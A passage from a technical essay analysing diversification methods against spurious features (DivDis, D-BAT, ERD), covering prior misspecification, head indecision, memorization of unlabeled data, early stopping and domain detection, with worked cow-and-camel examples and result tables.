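The penalty helps on four tasks and makes almost no difference on two. The gains are not large compared with the spreads. If the spreads are standard errors, the biggest gain, on CelebA-CC-4, is 1.9 times its uncertainty, and the gain on Waterbirds-CC is about equal to its uncertainty. If they are standard deviations over a few runs, the evidence is stronger, but a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is imprecise. On CelebA-CC-3, both versions of DivDis did worse than ordinary training, which reached 71.9%.

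Although the constant solution exists in theory, training apparently did not find it in these experiments, so the results don't suggest that the penalty prevented a collapse. If one head had given the same answer on all of U, the only alternative would have been something like the background classifier, and ordinary training reached only 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC. Even one such run among a handful would have pulled the average far below 77.5% and produced a spread much larger than 4.7.

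Accuracy over all test pictures changed by no more than 1.1 points on any task and fell slightly on three of the six. The penalty probably shifted a head's decision boundary, trading errors in one group for errors in another. Such a shift can raise the accuracy of the worst group while leaving overall accuracy nearly unchanged. If this is right, the penalty mostly adjusts a feature that the head has already found.

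Lee and colleagues varied the weight λ₂ widely across tasks. They used 10 on their toy task, on pairs of digits and objects, and on chest X-rays. On the original Waterbirds data they tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They compared 0 with 10 on Waterbirds-CC and the CelebA tasks, and 0 with 0.1 on MultiNLI-CC, where the weight on mutual information was 1,000, ten thousand times as large as 0.1. If the prior gave each of the three classes a probability of one third, a completely constant head would have incurred a penalty of at most 0.1 · ln 3 ≈ 0.11. So small a term probably had little effect, and the gain on MultiNLI-CC may well be noise.

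### The cost of a wrong prior

People usually take the prior from the source data, which makes sense only if U has similar class proportions. But they use these methods when U differs from the source data, and the class proportions may differ too.

Suppose U contains a hundred pictures, of which 20 show cows and 80 show camels, with half of each on grass. The prior is 50/50. A confident animal head then pays

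0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19

At λ₂ = 10, that adds 1.93 to the objective for the correct labeling. By comparison, a head that assigned probability 1/2 to each class on all the source data would have a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Both terms are zero for each of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ balanced labelings that are independent of the background. With a wrong prior, the objective therefore ranks all these arbitrary labelings above the animal labeling.

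Small errors add little to the loss, though, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the error. With a prior of 30%, the penalty for the same head is only about 0.026.

A head can also avoid the penalty without changing its answers, because the penalty applies to average probabilities. Suppose 20% of the animals are cows and 80% are camels, and the animal head gives the correct label a probability of 1 for each cow but only 0.625 for each camel. Its average probability for "cow" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which matches the prior, and its mutual information with the background head is still zero. The wrong proportions in the prior have lowered the head's confidence on camels, but all its answers are still correct.

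This solution requires the head to be uncertain about every camel in U, including the camels on sand that look like the source data. If source training keeps the head confident about those, it can remove the marginal penalty only by giving the 40 camels on grass a 75% probability of being cows, the label the background head also gives them. This raises the mutual information from 0 to 0.19, so training has to compromise between the two terms.

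The compromise depends on the weights. If mutual information and the penalty count equally, the total is lowest when the head gives camels on grass a 37.5% probability of being cows, so it still classifies them correctly. But the published code returns only a quarter of the mutual information for two heads. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and the penalty counts in full for each head, the total is lowest at about 60%, and the head gets every camel on grass wrong. The penalty, which is meant to prevent degenerate solutions, then pushes the head back towards the unintended feature.

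Lee and colleagues report that DivDis isn't very sensitive to the prior. They tried values between 0 and 1 on Waterbirds, and even 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%. This is evidence against the worst case above, but it comes from one dataset, and two of its features make it an easy test.

The training set is about 77% one kind of bird and 23% the other. If U has similar proportions and 0.1 refers to the rarer bird, the prior is wrong by only 13 percentage points, and the true concept incurs a penalty of about 0.07. A head could come close to that prior just by adjusting its confidence, since its average predicted probability for the rarer bird can be anywhere between about 12% and 62% while every answer stays correct. If 0.1 instead refers to the more common bird, the penalty is about 1.25, and the result is much more impressive.

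The second feature is that the original Waterbirds training set includes labeled pictures of 240 birds on the "wrong" background, about 5% of the total. Misclassifying these pictures to satisfy the prior increases the head's source loss. When bird type and background are completely correlated, there are no such pictures, so nothing in the source data corrects the head.

Lee and colleagues varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on Waterbirds and found that accuracy on held-out source data rose and fell together with worst-group accuracy on the target data. They conclude that labeled source data are enough for tuning the weights. But if the source data contain no camels on grass, a head that fails only on those images because of a wrong prior will still have perfect source accuracy.

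The class proportions can instead be estimated from U, but a person has to label some of it. Counting the predictions of a classifier that does well on the source data won't work here, because a head that predicts from the background would give the share of grass pictures instead of the share of cows. A person already labels 16 pictures in DivDis, but these are the ones on which the heads differ most, so they are not a fair sample. If 20% of the pictures in U show cows, labeling 16 random pictures would give that share with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Small errors in the proportions do little harm, so even this rough estimate could be much better than assuming 50/50.

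### Indecision and reversed proportions in D-BAT

D-BAT has no marginal penalty, and its loss behaves differently for undecided predictions. If the second head assigns each class a probability of 50%, the bracket in the agreement loss is ½ · p₁(0) + ½ · p₁(1) = ½. The loss is therefore −ln ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every picture, whatever the first head predicts.

An undecided head's loss is far above the 0.20 for confident opposition, so indecision doesn't minimize the loss. But on the eight pictures, the undecided head has a lower average loss than the animal head, whose loss is 0.20 on half of them and 1.71 on the other half. When both heads are 90% confident, the animal head has to disagree with the background head on more than about 67% of U to have a lower average loss than an undecided head. At 99% confidence, it has to disagree on more than about 83%, because the loss for agreeing is much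 higher.

A head can also get a low loss by giving every picture the same answer, without learning anything about camels. If 80 of 100 pictures have grass in the background, a head that always answers "camel" disagrees with the background head on those 80. At 90% confidence, its loss is 0.50, lower than an undecided head's.

If c is the first head's probability of "cow", y is the second head's, and b is the bracketed term in the formula, then the slope of the loss with respect to y is (2c − 1)/b. This slope is zero when the first head is exactly undecided and about 50 when both heads give "cow" 99%. Almost all the pressure to disagree therefore falls on pictures that the first head is sure about.

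This matters if the first head uses both features. Suppose it weighs animal and background equally. It is then certain about cows on grass and camels on sand, and undecided about cows on sand and camels on grass. The undecided pictures are the ones that could separate the two features, but the agreement loss is flat on all of them. On the other pictures, the loss pushes the second head to contradict correct answers. Pagliardini and colleagues avoid this in their constructed datasets because the first model relies almost wholly on the simpler feature, but an engineer with a better first model could have this problem.

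D-BAT's optimal labeling also reverses the class proportions of the first head. If the first head labels 80 of a hundred pictures "cow" and 20 "camel", the labeling with the lowest loss has 20 "cow" and 80 "camel". This is correct if U holds only exceptions, since the pictures with grass then show camels. But if U contains 80 cows, a head that labels only 20 pictures "cow" must be wrong on at least 60, whatever features it uses.

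Known class proportions limit how much disagreement can be real. If labeling by animal and labeling by background each give "cow" for 80% of the pictures in U, the two labelings can differ on at most 40% of them, so a head that disagrees on more must be wrong on some pictures. An 80% prior could also expose the reversal, because the reversed head would incur a marginal penalty of about 0.83. If the classes were evenly split, the penalty could not detect the reversal, because the reversed predictions would also be split 50/50.

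With more than two classes, an undecided second head can have a loss below ln 2. If D-BAT merges all classes except the one that the first head predicts, and the first head is certain, a second head that spreads its probability evenly over q classes has a loss of −ln(1 − 1/q). For the 65 classes of Office-Home, this is about 0.016, close to the loss of 0 for perfect disagreement.

The published algorithm keeps the second head's top class instead, so an uncertain second head can get a lower loss by agreeing with the first. Suppose the first head gives "cow" a probability of 100%, and the second gives 40% to "camel", 35% to "cow" and 25% to "horse". The loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the second head gives 40% to "cow" and 35% to "camel", the loss falls to −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The loss value is therefore a poor way to compare two uncertain heads. Training probably still works, because at any given moment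 gradient descent lowers the probability of an agreed top class or raises that of a different one.

Indecision also makes D-BAT's results on uncertainty harder to interpret. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five classes of small photographs and tested them on images from other classes. For most images, the highest probability in a group's combined prediction was below 0.7, whereas two standard methods often gave more than 0.9. They wanted low combined confidence, but it can arise either from confident models that contradict each other or from models that are each unsure. Only the first case would suggest that the models had learned different features.

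### Adding a confidence term

One remedy for undecided predictions is to reward confident ones on U. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) does this for unlabeled data that include outliers, which are inputs from none of the known classes. It adds a loss from semi-supervised learning, which trains on labeled and unlabeled data together, to the mutual information loss between heads. Each head trains partly on its own predictions for the unlabeled data, which reinforces its early predictions. The mutual information term is meant to make these predictions differ between heads.

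Self-training of this kind usually makes predictions more confident, which would discourage a head from staying undecided. Confidence is especially important for this method because it flags outliers by how much the heads' predictions differ. Two undecided heads give identical probabilities, which would make an outlier look like an ordinary input. However, self-training also reinforces a head's existing predictions, whether right or wrong. ACE, from Daniels and colleagues, also uses self-training to encourage confident disagreement.

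At least one disagreement loss encourages indecision. *Disagreement cross-entropy*, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains a classifier to avoid a given label and spread its prediction as evenly as possible over the other classes. If it must disagree with "cow" and the other classes are "camel" and "horse", it should give those two equal probability. This makes sense for a method that only needs to detect a harmful change in the data, but it would not help an engineer who wants a second classifier to use. With only two classes, the prediction cannot be spread because only one other class remains.

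A confidence term can't replace the marginal penalty, since a head that always answers "cow" with 99% probability is already highly confident. The confidence term rules out the undecided head and the hesitant copy, while the marginal penalty with an even prior rules out the constant head. Together, they still allow the 36 balanced labelings of the eight pictures, including the one that arbitrarily separates every near-identical pair.

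## Memorizing the unlabeled points

The counts so far cover every possible labeling of U, whether or not a network could produce it. The head that splits each near-identical pair, for example, requires a network that can memorize answers for individual pictures in U while fitting the source data. Most modern networks are large enough to do this.

### Networks can fit any labels

The classic evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. The new labels had no relation to the images, but an Inception network with 1.6 million weights still fitted every training label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network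 fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings as with the true labels, and training took at most a few times longer.

They also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned what real pattern was left and memorized the rest. This experiment is closer to the problem here, where a second head trains on correct labels for the source data and, in effect, on whatever answers the disagreement loss favors for U.

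Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labeling of n points with d coordinates each. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so with 10,000 source pictures and 1,000 pictures in U, 25,072 weights are enough to label the source data correctly and give U any of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings. The ResNet-50 networks in D-BAT's larger experiments have about 25 million weights.

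The proof doesn't cover what the network does with other inputs, but a network can memorize answers and still follow a general rule elsewhere. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The trained models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly all new sums right. A second head could likewise follow the background everywhere except on the pictures it memorized.

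Pagliardini and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to train without unlabeled data. They searched for a small change to each training point that would make two models disagree, then trained on the changed points. This worked for points in a plane, but they report that it fails for deep networks on complex inputs, because a tiny change that produces disagreement is nearly always easy to find. Two such networks can therefore disagree right next to a training example without using different features.

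A copy of the background head lowers both disagreement losses by memorizing the opposite answer for even a few pictures in U, and it remains a copy on new pictures. If a fully confident copy does this for a tenth of U, spread evenly over grass and sand, its mutual information with the background head falls from 0.69 to 0.37. Under the agreement loss at 90% confidence, memorizing a picture lowers that picture's term from 1.71 to 0.20.

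### How soon memorization starts

Large capacity shows only that a network can memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates Zhang and colleagues' question of why training on real labels usually finds a function that generalizes, even though the functions these networks can learn do not form a simple class. Whether a second head memorizes the unlabeled points also depends on which solution training finds first.

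Experiments with wrong labels are a good guide. If the disagreement loss pushes the second head to call a cow on grass in U a "camel", that picture acts like a mislabeled training example, because the source data contain many similar pictures labeled "cow".

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed fully connected networks as they trained on data with 20% to 80% label noise. After five epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data), the networks had memorized at most 3% of the corrupted labels, and they still gave the true class for 83% to 96% of the examples with corrupted labels. After 200 epochs, they had memorized 96% to 98% of the corrupted labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began.

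The language models in *Reason to Rote* also learned the rule first. By step 4,000 they gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although they had never seen those correct answers. They started to memorize the wrong labels only after that.

A second head that sees each unlabeled picture only a few times may therefore learn a general rule without having time to memorize the pictures. D-BAT's training runs were much longer. The standard split of the bird photographs has 4,795 training and 1,199 validation pictures, and Pagliardini and colleagues used the validation pictures as U. If each step drew equally from both sets, as in their published algorithm, the network went through U about 1,200 times in 300 epochs.

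The order can also reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learned wrong labels faster than correct ones when every training step used the whole dataset. This happened in the main task, modular arithmetic, and early in training on handwritten digits. Similar inputs often have different answers in modular arithmetic, so correct labels give little help with similar examples, but similar pictures of digits usually share a label, so this probably doesn't explain the result. The paper proposes that a wrong label can produce a larger update per example. Larger networks memorized faster, and the gap between wrong and correct labels was widest when few labels were wrong.

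Resistance to memorization may also depend on what the network has already learned. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) conjectures that models with high accuracy on clean test data take longer to fit randomly labeled held-out inputs, and supports this with a convergence analysis. If so, a second head that starts from good features should be slower to memorize arbitrary answers for U. But "good" here means accurate on data like the source, and a background detector is perfectly accurate on such data when the correlation is complete.

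### Too few functions to memorize

Memorization is impossible if the heads that fit the source data cannot produce every labeling of U. The usual measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is is VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can separate three points in every possible way, provided the points are not in a row, but cannot do this for any four points.

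By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)ᵈ different labelings of n points when n ≥ d. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 2 × 10²⁴, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ possible labelings.

Minimizing the loss may still not produce the animal labeling. About 2.5% of all labelings of 1,000 evenly split pictures have exactly zero mutual information with a confident background head. If the reachable labelings were a random sample, about 5 × 10²² of them would also have zero loss. The bound guarantees that the head's labels follow some rule covering many pictures at once, rather than being set picture by picture, but that rule may be useless.

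Large networks do not meet the condition on size alone. By Zhang and colleagues' construction, a network with only 25,072 weights can produce every labeling of 11,000 pictures, so its VC dimension is at least 11,000.

A linear head on a frozen backbone is more limited. A ResNet-50 turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, so a linear head on them has VC dimension 2,049. Such a head may still be able to memorize 1,000 pictures, depending on how tightly the source data constrain it. With 10,000 pictures, it can produce at most about 2⁷⁶⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings. Requiring the head to fit the source data as well reduces that number further.

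An engineer also needs to know whether the disagreement on U will carry over to new pictures. The relevant idea is uniform convergence, which means that, for all candidate heads at once, the rate of disagreement on U is close to the rate on the distribution U was drawn from.

The calculation is easy for D-BAT because its first head is frozen before it sees U. For one second head picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the two rates differ by more than t with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). But training picks the second head after seeing U, so the bound has to hold for every candidate. With M candidates, adding up the probabilities gives

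t = √[ ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 1,000 pictures and δ = 5%, t is about 0.094. A head that disagrees on 40% of U must then disagree on at least 30% of fresh pictures.

A head that disagrees on half of U and nowhere else has a gap of 0.5. Ruling it out requires more than 2 · ln(2M/δ) pictures, or about 1.1 billion if M counts every setting of 25 million 32-bit weights. This bound is far too pessimistic for training in practice, but it shows why the argument can't rule out such a head for a ResNet-50 with a U of ordinary size.

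For classes with infinitely many functions, a similar bound uses the VC dimension d, but it is loose. With d = 10 and a frozen first head, one textbook version gives t ≈ 0.73 for 1,000 pictures and about 0.1 for 100,000. So even a very simple class may need a large U before the bound guarantees much.

Uniform convergence rules out only the failures that depend on the particular sample. The two greenness heads and the camera detector remain possible, because their disagreements carry over to new pictures. The guarantee also covers only new pictures from the same distribution as U.

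### How D-BAT sets its weight

Pagliardini and colleagues give memorization as one reason why the weight α on their agreement loss ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶. They explain that a high-capacity network can more easily overfit the unlabeled data and disagree there without using different features on the source data. They observed that ResNets needed a smaller α than the much smaller LeNets they used for digits.

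Their second reason is that disagreement can force errors when U resembles the source data. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, U comes from another hospital but contains the same two classes. A model trained the ordinary way classifies about 80% of the test images there correctly, so a second model that contradicted it on every image would be wrong on about 80%.

The table gives the settings for the three natural datasets, with test accuracy in percent when U comes from the test distribution.

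| Dataset | Network | α | Epochs | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁴ | 300 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 88.7 ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 50.4 ± 1.0 | 51.1 ± 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.3 |

Capacity does not explain the order of these values. The smaller ResNet-18 has a smaller α than the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and the two ResNet-50 values differ by a factor of a hundred. Pagliardini and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with α = 0.2 for their uncertainty experiment on CIFAR-10, which is 20,000 times the value for Office-Home. The unlabeled images in that experiment came from classes missing from the source data, so disagreement did no harm. This fits the second reason better than the first. Isolating the effect of capacity would require changing the network's size while keeping the data the same.

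Still, it is easy to see how a small α discourages memorization. Take an evenly mixed U, a fully confident first head, and a second head that uses the animal and cannot tell U from the source data. Usual pairings make up all of the source data and half of U. If the second head gives the correct label on them a probability q, the part of the objective that depends on q is

−ln q − (α/2) · ln(1 − q)

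This expression is lowest at q = 1/(1 + α/2). At α = 1, q is 67%, so the head's answers stay correct but it loses confidence, and the expression equals 0.95. At α = 10⁻⁴, q is 99.995% and the expression is about 0.0005. The head can remove this remaining loss only by treating pictures in U differently from source pictures that look the same, either by memorizing the pictures in U or by recognizing that they come from U. With the smaller α, either method has about 1,750 times less loss to remove.

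A small α also delays disagreement. A two-class head computes log-odds before converting them to a probability. On a source picture, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. On a picture in U, the slope of the agreement loss is at most 1 before it is multiplied by α. At α = 10⁻⁴, the gradient toward disagreement on a picture of a cow on grass in U cannot match the opposing gradient from a similar source picture until p on the source picture reaches about 99.99%. On Camelyon17, the figure is 99.9999%.

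The large gain on Camelyon17 is therefore surprising, and it is hard to tell from the final accuracies alone how such a weak term produced it. But memorization isn't a good explanation, since memorized answers for U would not help with test images outside U.

Pagliardini and colleagues chose α by the average accuracy of the two models on labeled validation data. On Waterbirds, the same images served as U and as the validation set. A second model that had memorized wrong answers for U would have scored badly on them, and the search would have rejected the α that produced it. On Office-Home, the validation images came from the test domain. An engineer without labels for U or similar data can't tune α this way.

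### Arbitrary labels and early stopping

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) relies on early stopping to control memorization. Its method, ERD, is designed to detect inputs from classes that are absent from the source data. In the paper's example, a hospital has labeled X-rays of known diseases and collects a new unlabeled batch every week. Most of the new X-rays show familiar conditions, but some may show a new disease.

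ERD starts from a classifier that works well on the source data. It picks one known class c, gives that label to every picture in U, and trains a copy of the classifier on the source data and U together. It keeps the version from training that is most accurate on held-out labeled pictures of known classes. It repeats this with a different c for each member of the ensemble, usually three times.

When a familiar picture's true class is not c, the network learns the arbitrary label slowly, because the label is wrong and many correctly labeled source pictures resemble that picture. It learns the arbitrary label faster for a picture of a new disease, because no source picture shows that disease. If training stops at the right time, every member gives familiar pictures their true class but gives novel pictures its own arbitrary one. ERD measures how far the members' class probabilities differ on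 each picture and flags those where the average difference is above a threshold.

In one experiment on photographs of house numbers, the digits 0 to 4 were the familiar classes and 5 to 9 were the novel ones. The network learned the arbitrary label for the novel digits first and for the familiar digits much later. Validation accuracy began to fall after seven epochs, when the network started giving the arbitrary label to held-out familiar digits too.

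*Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, an earlier paper by Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, explains that without such a limit, a sufficiently complex network fits the arbitrary label on all of U, so the ensemble disagrees on familiar and novel pictures alike. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* similarly reports that training models for many epochs to disagree on small test sets that resemble the source data often lowers their accuracy on unseen data. Its method also monitors a validation set, and the user sets how far performance may drop.

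Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists in a simplified setting. Gradient descent trains a wide two-layer network on points in tight clusters of similar size. Clusters with different labels lie well apart, no novel point falls in a cluster whose label differs from c, and only a small share of the points in any cluster have wrong labels. The stopping time depends on how easily the network can separate the cluster centers. At that time, with high probability, the network predicts the true class on all familiar points and c on all novel ones. The result holds throughout a small neighborhood of each center, so it also covers fresh points there.

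The proof relies on a theorem by Li and colleagues about early stopping under label noise. According to *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they also showed that a network's weights must move far from their starting values to overfit wrong labels. Early stopping limits this movement.

The experiments had a larger share of wrong labels than the proof allows. With q classes, the proof limits wrong labels to 1/(4(q − 1)) of any cluster, which is 6.25% for five classes. When Țifrea and colleagues treated half of CIFAR-10 as familiar, each familiar class had about 4,000 source pictures and 500 in U, so about 11% of the labels were wrong in each of the four classes other than c. ERD still worked, so the limit seems stricter than necessary. However, the theorem concerns gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization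 Coexistence* found that models trained this way learn wrong labels first.

The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that ERD ranks a random novel picture above a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5. "Ordinary ensemble" means several networks trained only on the source data, and "Source-or-U classifier" means one early-stopped network trained to tell U from the source data.

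| Familiar and novel classes | Ordinary ensemble | Source-or-U classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, half and half | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, half and half | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that flags 95% of novel pictures, ERD correctly recognizes 57% of familiar ones, compared with 39% for the ordinary ensemble. On a set of medical images, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 for the best competing method to 0.91. The earlier paper attributes the 0.91 to a variant with longer training and gives 0.89 for ERD itself. The average includes a score of 0.46, no better than guessing, for ERD on new diseases in one collection of chest X-rays.

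ERD's success does not come from memorizing U. An ensemble of five had an average AUROC of 0.95 both on the pictures in U and on new ones. Over eight comparisons, the average was also higher with a WideResNet (0.96) than with a much smaller ResNet20 (0.93). Whether D-BAT's warning about capacity applies therefore depends on how long training lasts, because a large network that stops early need not memorize more than a small one.

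ERD's members disagree on inputs that look unfamiliar, which suits novelty detection. But ERD does not search for a second feature of the task, so it does not help an engineer who wants one head to classify by the animal and another by the background.

### The cost to a real second feature

Early stopping helps keep a network from fitting wrong labels, and for the same reason it can keep the second head from learning the animal feature. Suppose the source data contain 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, and U contains 25 pictures of each combination of animal and background. D-BAT pushes the second head to label all 50 sand pictures in U "cow", although 25 of them show camels.

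If the network represents pictures mainly by their background, all 550 sand pictures form one cluster, and 9% of them have the unusual label "cow". The ERD proof allows up to 25% unusual labels when there are two classes. In the proof's idealized setting, an early-stopped network would label every sand picture "camel", including the cows. The theorem used to guard against memorization would therefore also imply that the second head stays a copy of the first.

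If the network already separates cows on sand from camels on sand, the outcome is much better. Only the 25 camels count as mislabeled, about 5% of their cluster, and the network does not learn their wrong labels. The cows on sand form a separate cluster, for which the network learns the label "cow". Such small clusters violate the proof's requirement that clusters be similar in size, but ERD's experiments suggest the requirement is not essential. The network's starting features therefore determine whether early stopping helps or hurts.

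ERD's own results show a milder form of this problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the novel classes resemble the familiar ones, so the members were slow to fit the arbitrary label on the novel pictures. Validation accuracy started to fall around epoch 8, before the members had fit that label on all of them. Longer training would have increased disagreement on the novel pictures, but also on familiar ones. This conflict may be worse for a second feature than for a new class, because a cow on sand shares most of its pixels with the source pictures of sand.

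A fall in validation accuracy is also an imperfect signal for when to stop training. With a complete correlation, the animal head is perfect on held-out source data, so learning the animal doesn't trigger a stop, which is an advantage. But memorization may not trigger one either. The models in *Reason to Rote* still had near-perfect validation accuracy after memorizing the wrong sums. The rule works only if memorized answers also affect predictions on similar held-out pictures.

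A smaller α has a similar drawback. It reduces the reward for memorization, but it also reduces the reward for classifying the exceptions by animal in the same proportion. The exceptions are half of U, so if both heads give them the label that matches the background with 99% confidence, the heads' agreement adds about 2α to the objective. At α = 10⁻⁴ that is only 0.0002, so training may end before the second head has learned anything new.

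The animal feature does have an advantage, because no source picture directly discourages calling a cow on sand "cow", while many discourage calling a cow on grass "camel". The exceptions also all push the network towards the same rule, but memorized answers need separate adjustments. With enough training, a small α can therefore favor a real feature, provided the network learns that feature before it memorizes U. The experiments on wrong labels are only partly reassuring, because in them the network first learned the rule that ordinary training finds anyway, whereas the second feature is the one that ordinary training ignores.

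Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, seems to protect less well at its usual strength. Several of Zhang and colleagues' networks still fitted random labels with it, although AlexNet, an older image network, did not. Pagliardini and colleagues used the same weight decay for all three datasets in the table above and still had to adjust α. Strong enough weight decay would prevent memorization, but it would also suppress any real feature that needs large weights. Țifrea and colleagues considered two alternatives to early stopping: weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They preferred early stopping because they could choose the stopping time from a single training run.

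A frozen backbone limits memorization more reliably, but a head on top of it cannot recover a feature that the backbone has already discarded in favor of a simpler one. Pagliardini and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that uses a fixed encoder.

Collecting more unlabeled data avoids most of these drawbacks. If U is ten times as large and training takes the same number of steps, the network trains on each picture a tenth as often and has less chance to memorize it. The exceptions as a group still appear just as often, so the animal feature gets as much training as before. In practice, the benefit varies. When Țifrea and colleagues cut U from 5,000 pictures to 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the AUROC of a five-member ensemble fell from 0.93 to 0.87. Cutting U to 1,000 pictures changed the AUROC by only 0.01 on the house numbers and CIFAR-100.

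## Recognizing unlabeled inputs instead of learning a second feature

A larger U makes memorization harder, but a head can still learn what all the pictures in U have in common. The camera detector described earlier, for example, agrees with the background head on source pictures and disagrees with it on every picture with the new camera's grain. This is domain detection, in which the head changes its predictions because an input looks unlike the source data, without using a second feature of the task.

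Pagliardini and colleagues concede that D-BAT can take this shortcut, and their example shows how. A first model recognizes an African crowned crane by a simple feature that a porcupine in U also has. The second model must not call the porcupine a crane, and they expect it to use the crane's beak and red throat pouch instead. But it could also keep the first model's feature and add an exception for animals with four legs.

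### Why the two-bit theorem holds

D-BAT's Theorem 3.1, the two-bit result mentioned earlier, covers a case with no such shortcut. Color, shape and label are each 0 or 1, and in the source data all three are 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The first model predicts the label from color with certainty, and the theorem states that the best second model predicts it from shape.

To fit the source data, the second model must predict 0 when color and shape are both 0, and 1 when both are 1. The unlabeled data contain the other two inputs. When color is 1 and shape is 0, the first model gives class 1 a probability of 1, so the agreement loss is −ln of the probability that the second model gives class 0. When color is 0 and shape is 1, the loss is −ln of the probability that the second model gives class 1. The loss is lowest when both of the second model's probabilities are 1, so its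 prediction equals the shape on all four possible inputs.

In the theorem's statement, U is uniform over all combinations of color, shape and label that never occur in the source data. Read literally, this includes inputs whose color and shape match but whose label is wrong. A third of U would then look exactly like source data, and the agreement loss there would be infinite for any second model that fits the source data with certainty. The proof uses only the two inputs whose color and shape don't match, so the result requires a U that contains only those inputs.

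This extension is derived from the theorem but is not in the paper. It adds a third bit, a mark M, that is 0 on all source inputs and 1 on all unlabeled inputs. M could represent the camera's grain.

| Color | Shape | Mark | Occurs in | Goes by shape | Goes by color, reversed when the mark is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | source | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | source | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | U | 0 | 0 |
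| 0 | 1 | 1 | U | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | neither | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | neither | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | neither | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |

Both rules reach the optimum, although the second does not use shape. The data fix the answers on only four of the eight inputs, so 2⁴ = 16 rules reach the optimum. The two in the table differ on exactly the four inputs that occur in neither dataset, so more data from the same two distributions could not distinguish them. Theorem 3.1 therefore depends on there being no such mark.

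The same argument works for any two-class problem. If a second head agrees with the first on all source inputs and contradicts it on all of U, then checking whether the heads disagree perfectly detects whether an input came from the source data or U. Conversely, any such detector gives an optimal second head, which reverses the first head's answer when the detector indicates U and copies it otherwise. Each perfect detector therefore corresponds to exactly one optimal second head. With only color and shape, the only perfect detector is whether the two match, so a head that uses it must depend on shape. If a mark also distinguishes U from the source inputs, detecting the mark is easier.

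Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) illustrate the first half of this equivalence in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. In their example, two classifiers disagree on exactly the points of the new distribution. Older bounds on a classifier's error take the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, so they are too loose to be useful in this example.

### What a mark changes when U is mixed

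On an evenly mixed U, a head that detects the domain gets a lower agreement loss than the animal head. Without grain, a head's answers on source pictures tend to carry over to similar pictures in U. Grain removes this constraint, so the domain-detecting head can give the opposite answer to the background head on all eight pictures. At 90% confidence, its agreement loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.96 for the animal head.

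This incentive exists even when only some of the unlabeled pictures carry the mark. Suppose grain appears on a tenth of U, equally often on each kind of picture. A head that classifies clear pictures by the animal but contradicts the background head on grainy ones has a loss of about 0.88. Its advantage over the animal head grows in proportion to the share of marked pictures.

Reversing the background head's predictions on grainy pictures doesn't help under DivDis, because mutual information is as high for an opposite as for a copy. But the second head could instead classify grainy pictures by brightness, provided that brightness splits U evenly and is unrelated to the background, or give each class 50% on every grainy picture. Both options have zero mutual information with the background head and zero marginal penalty under an even prior, and neither conflicts with the source data, which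 contain no grain. Their loss is equal to the animal head's, not lower, so DivDis is less prone to domain detection than D-BAT here, but its objective doesn't rule it out.

### D-BAT with unlabeled data from elsewhere

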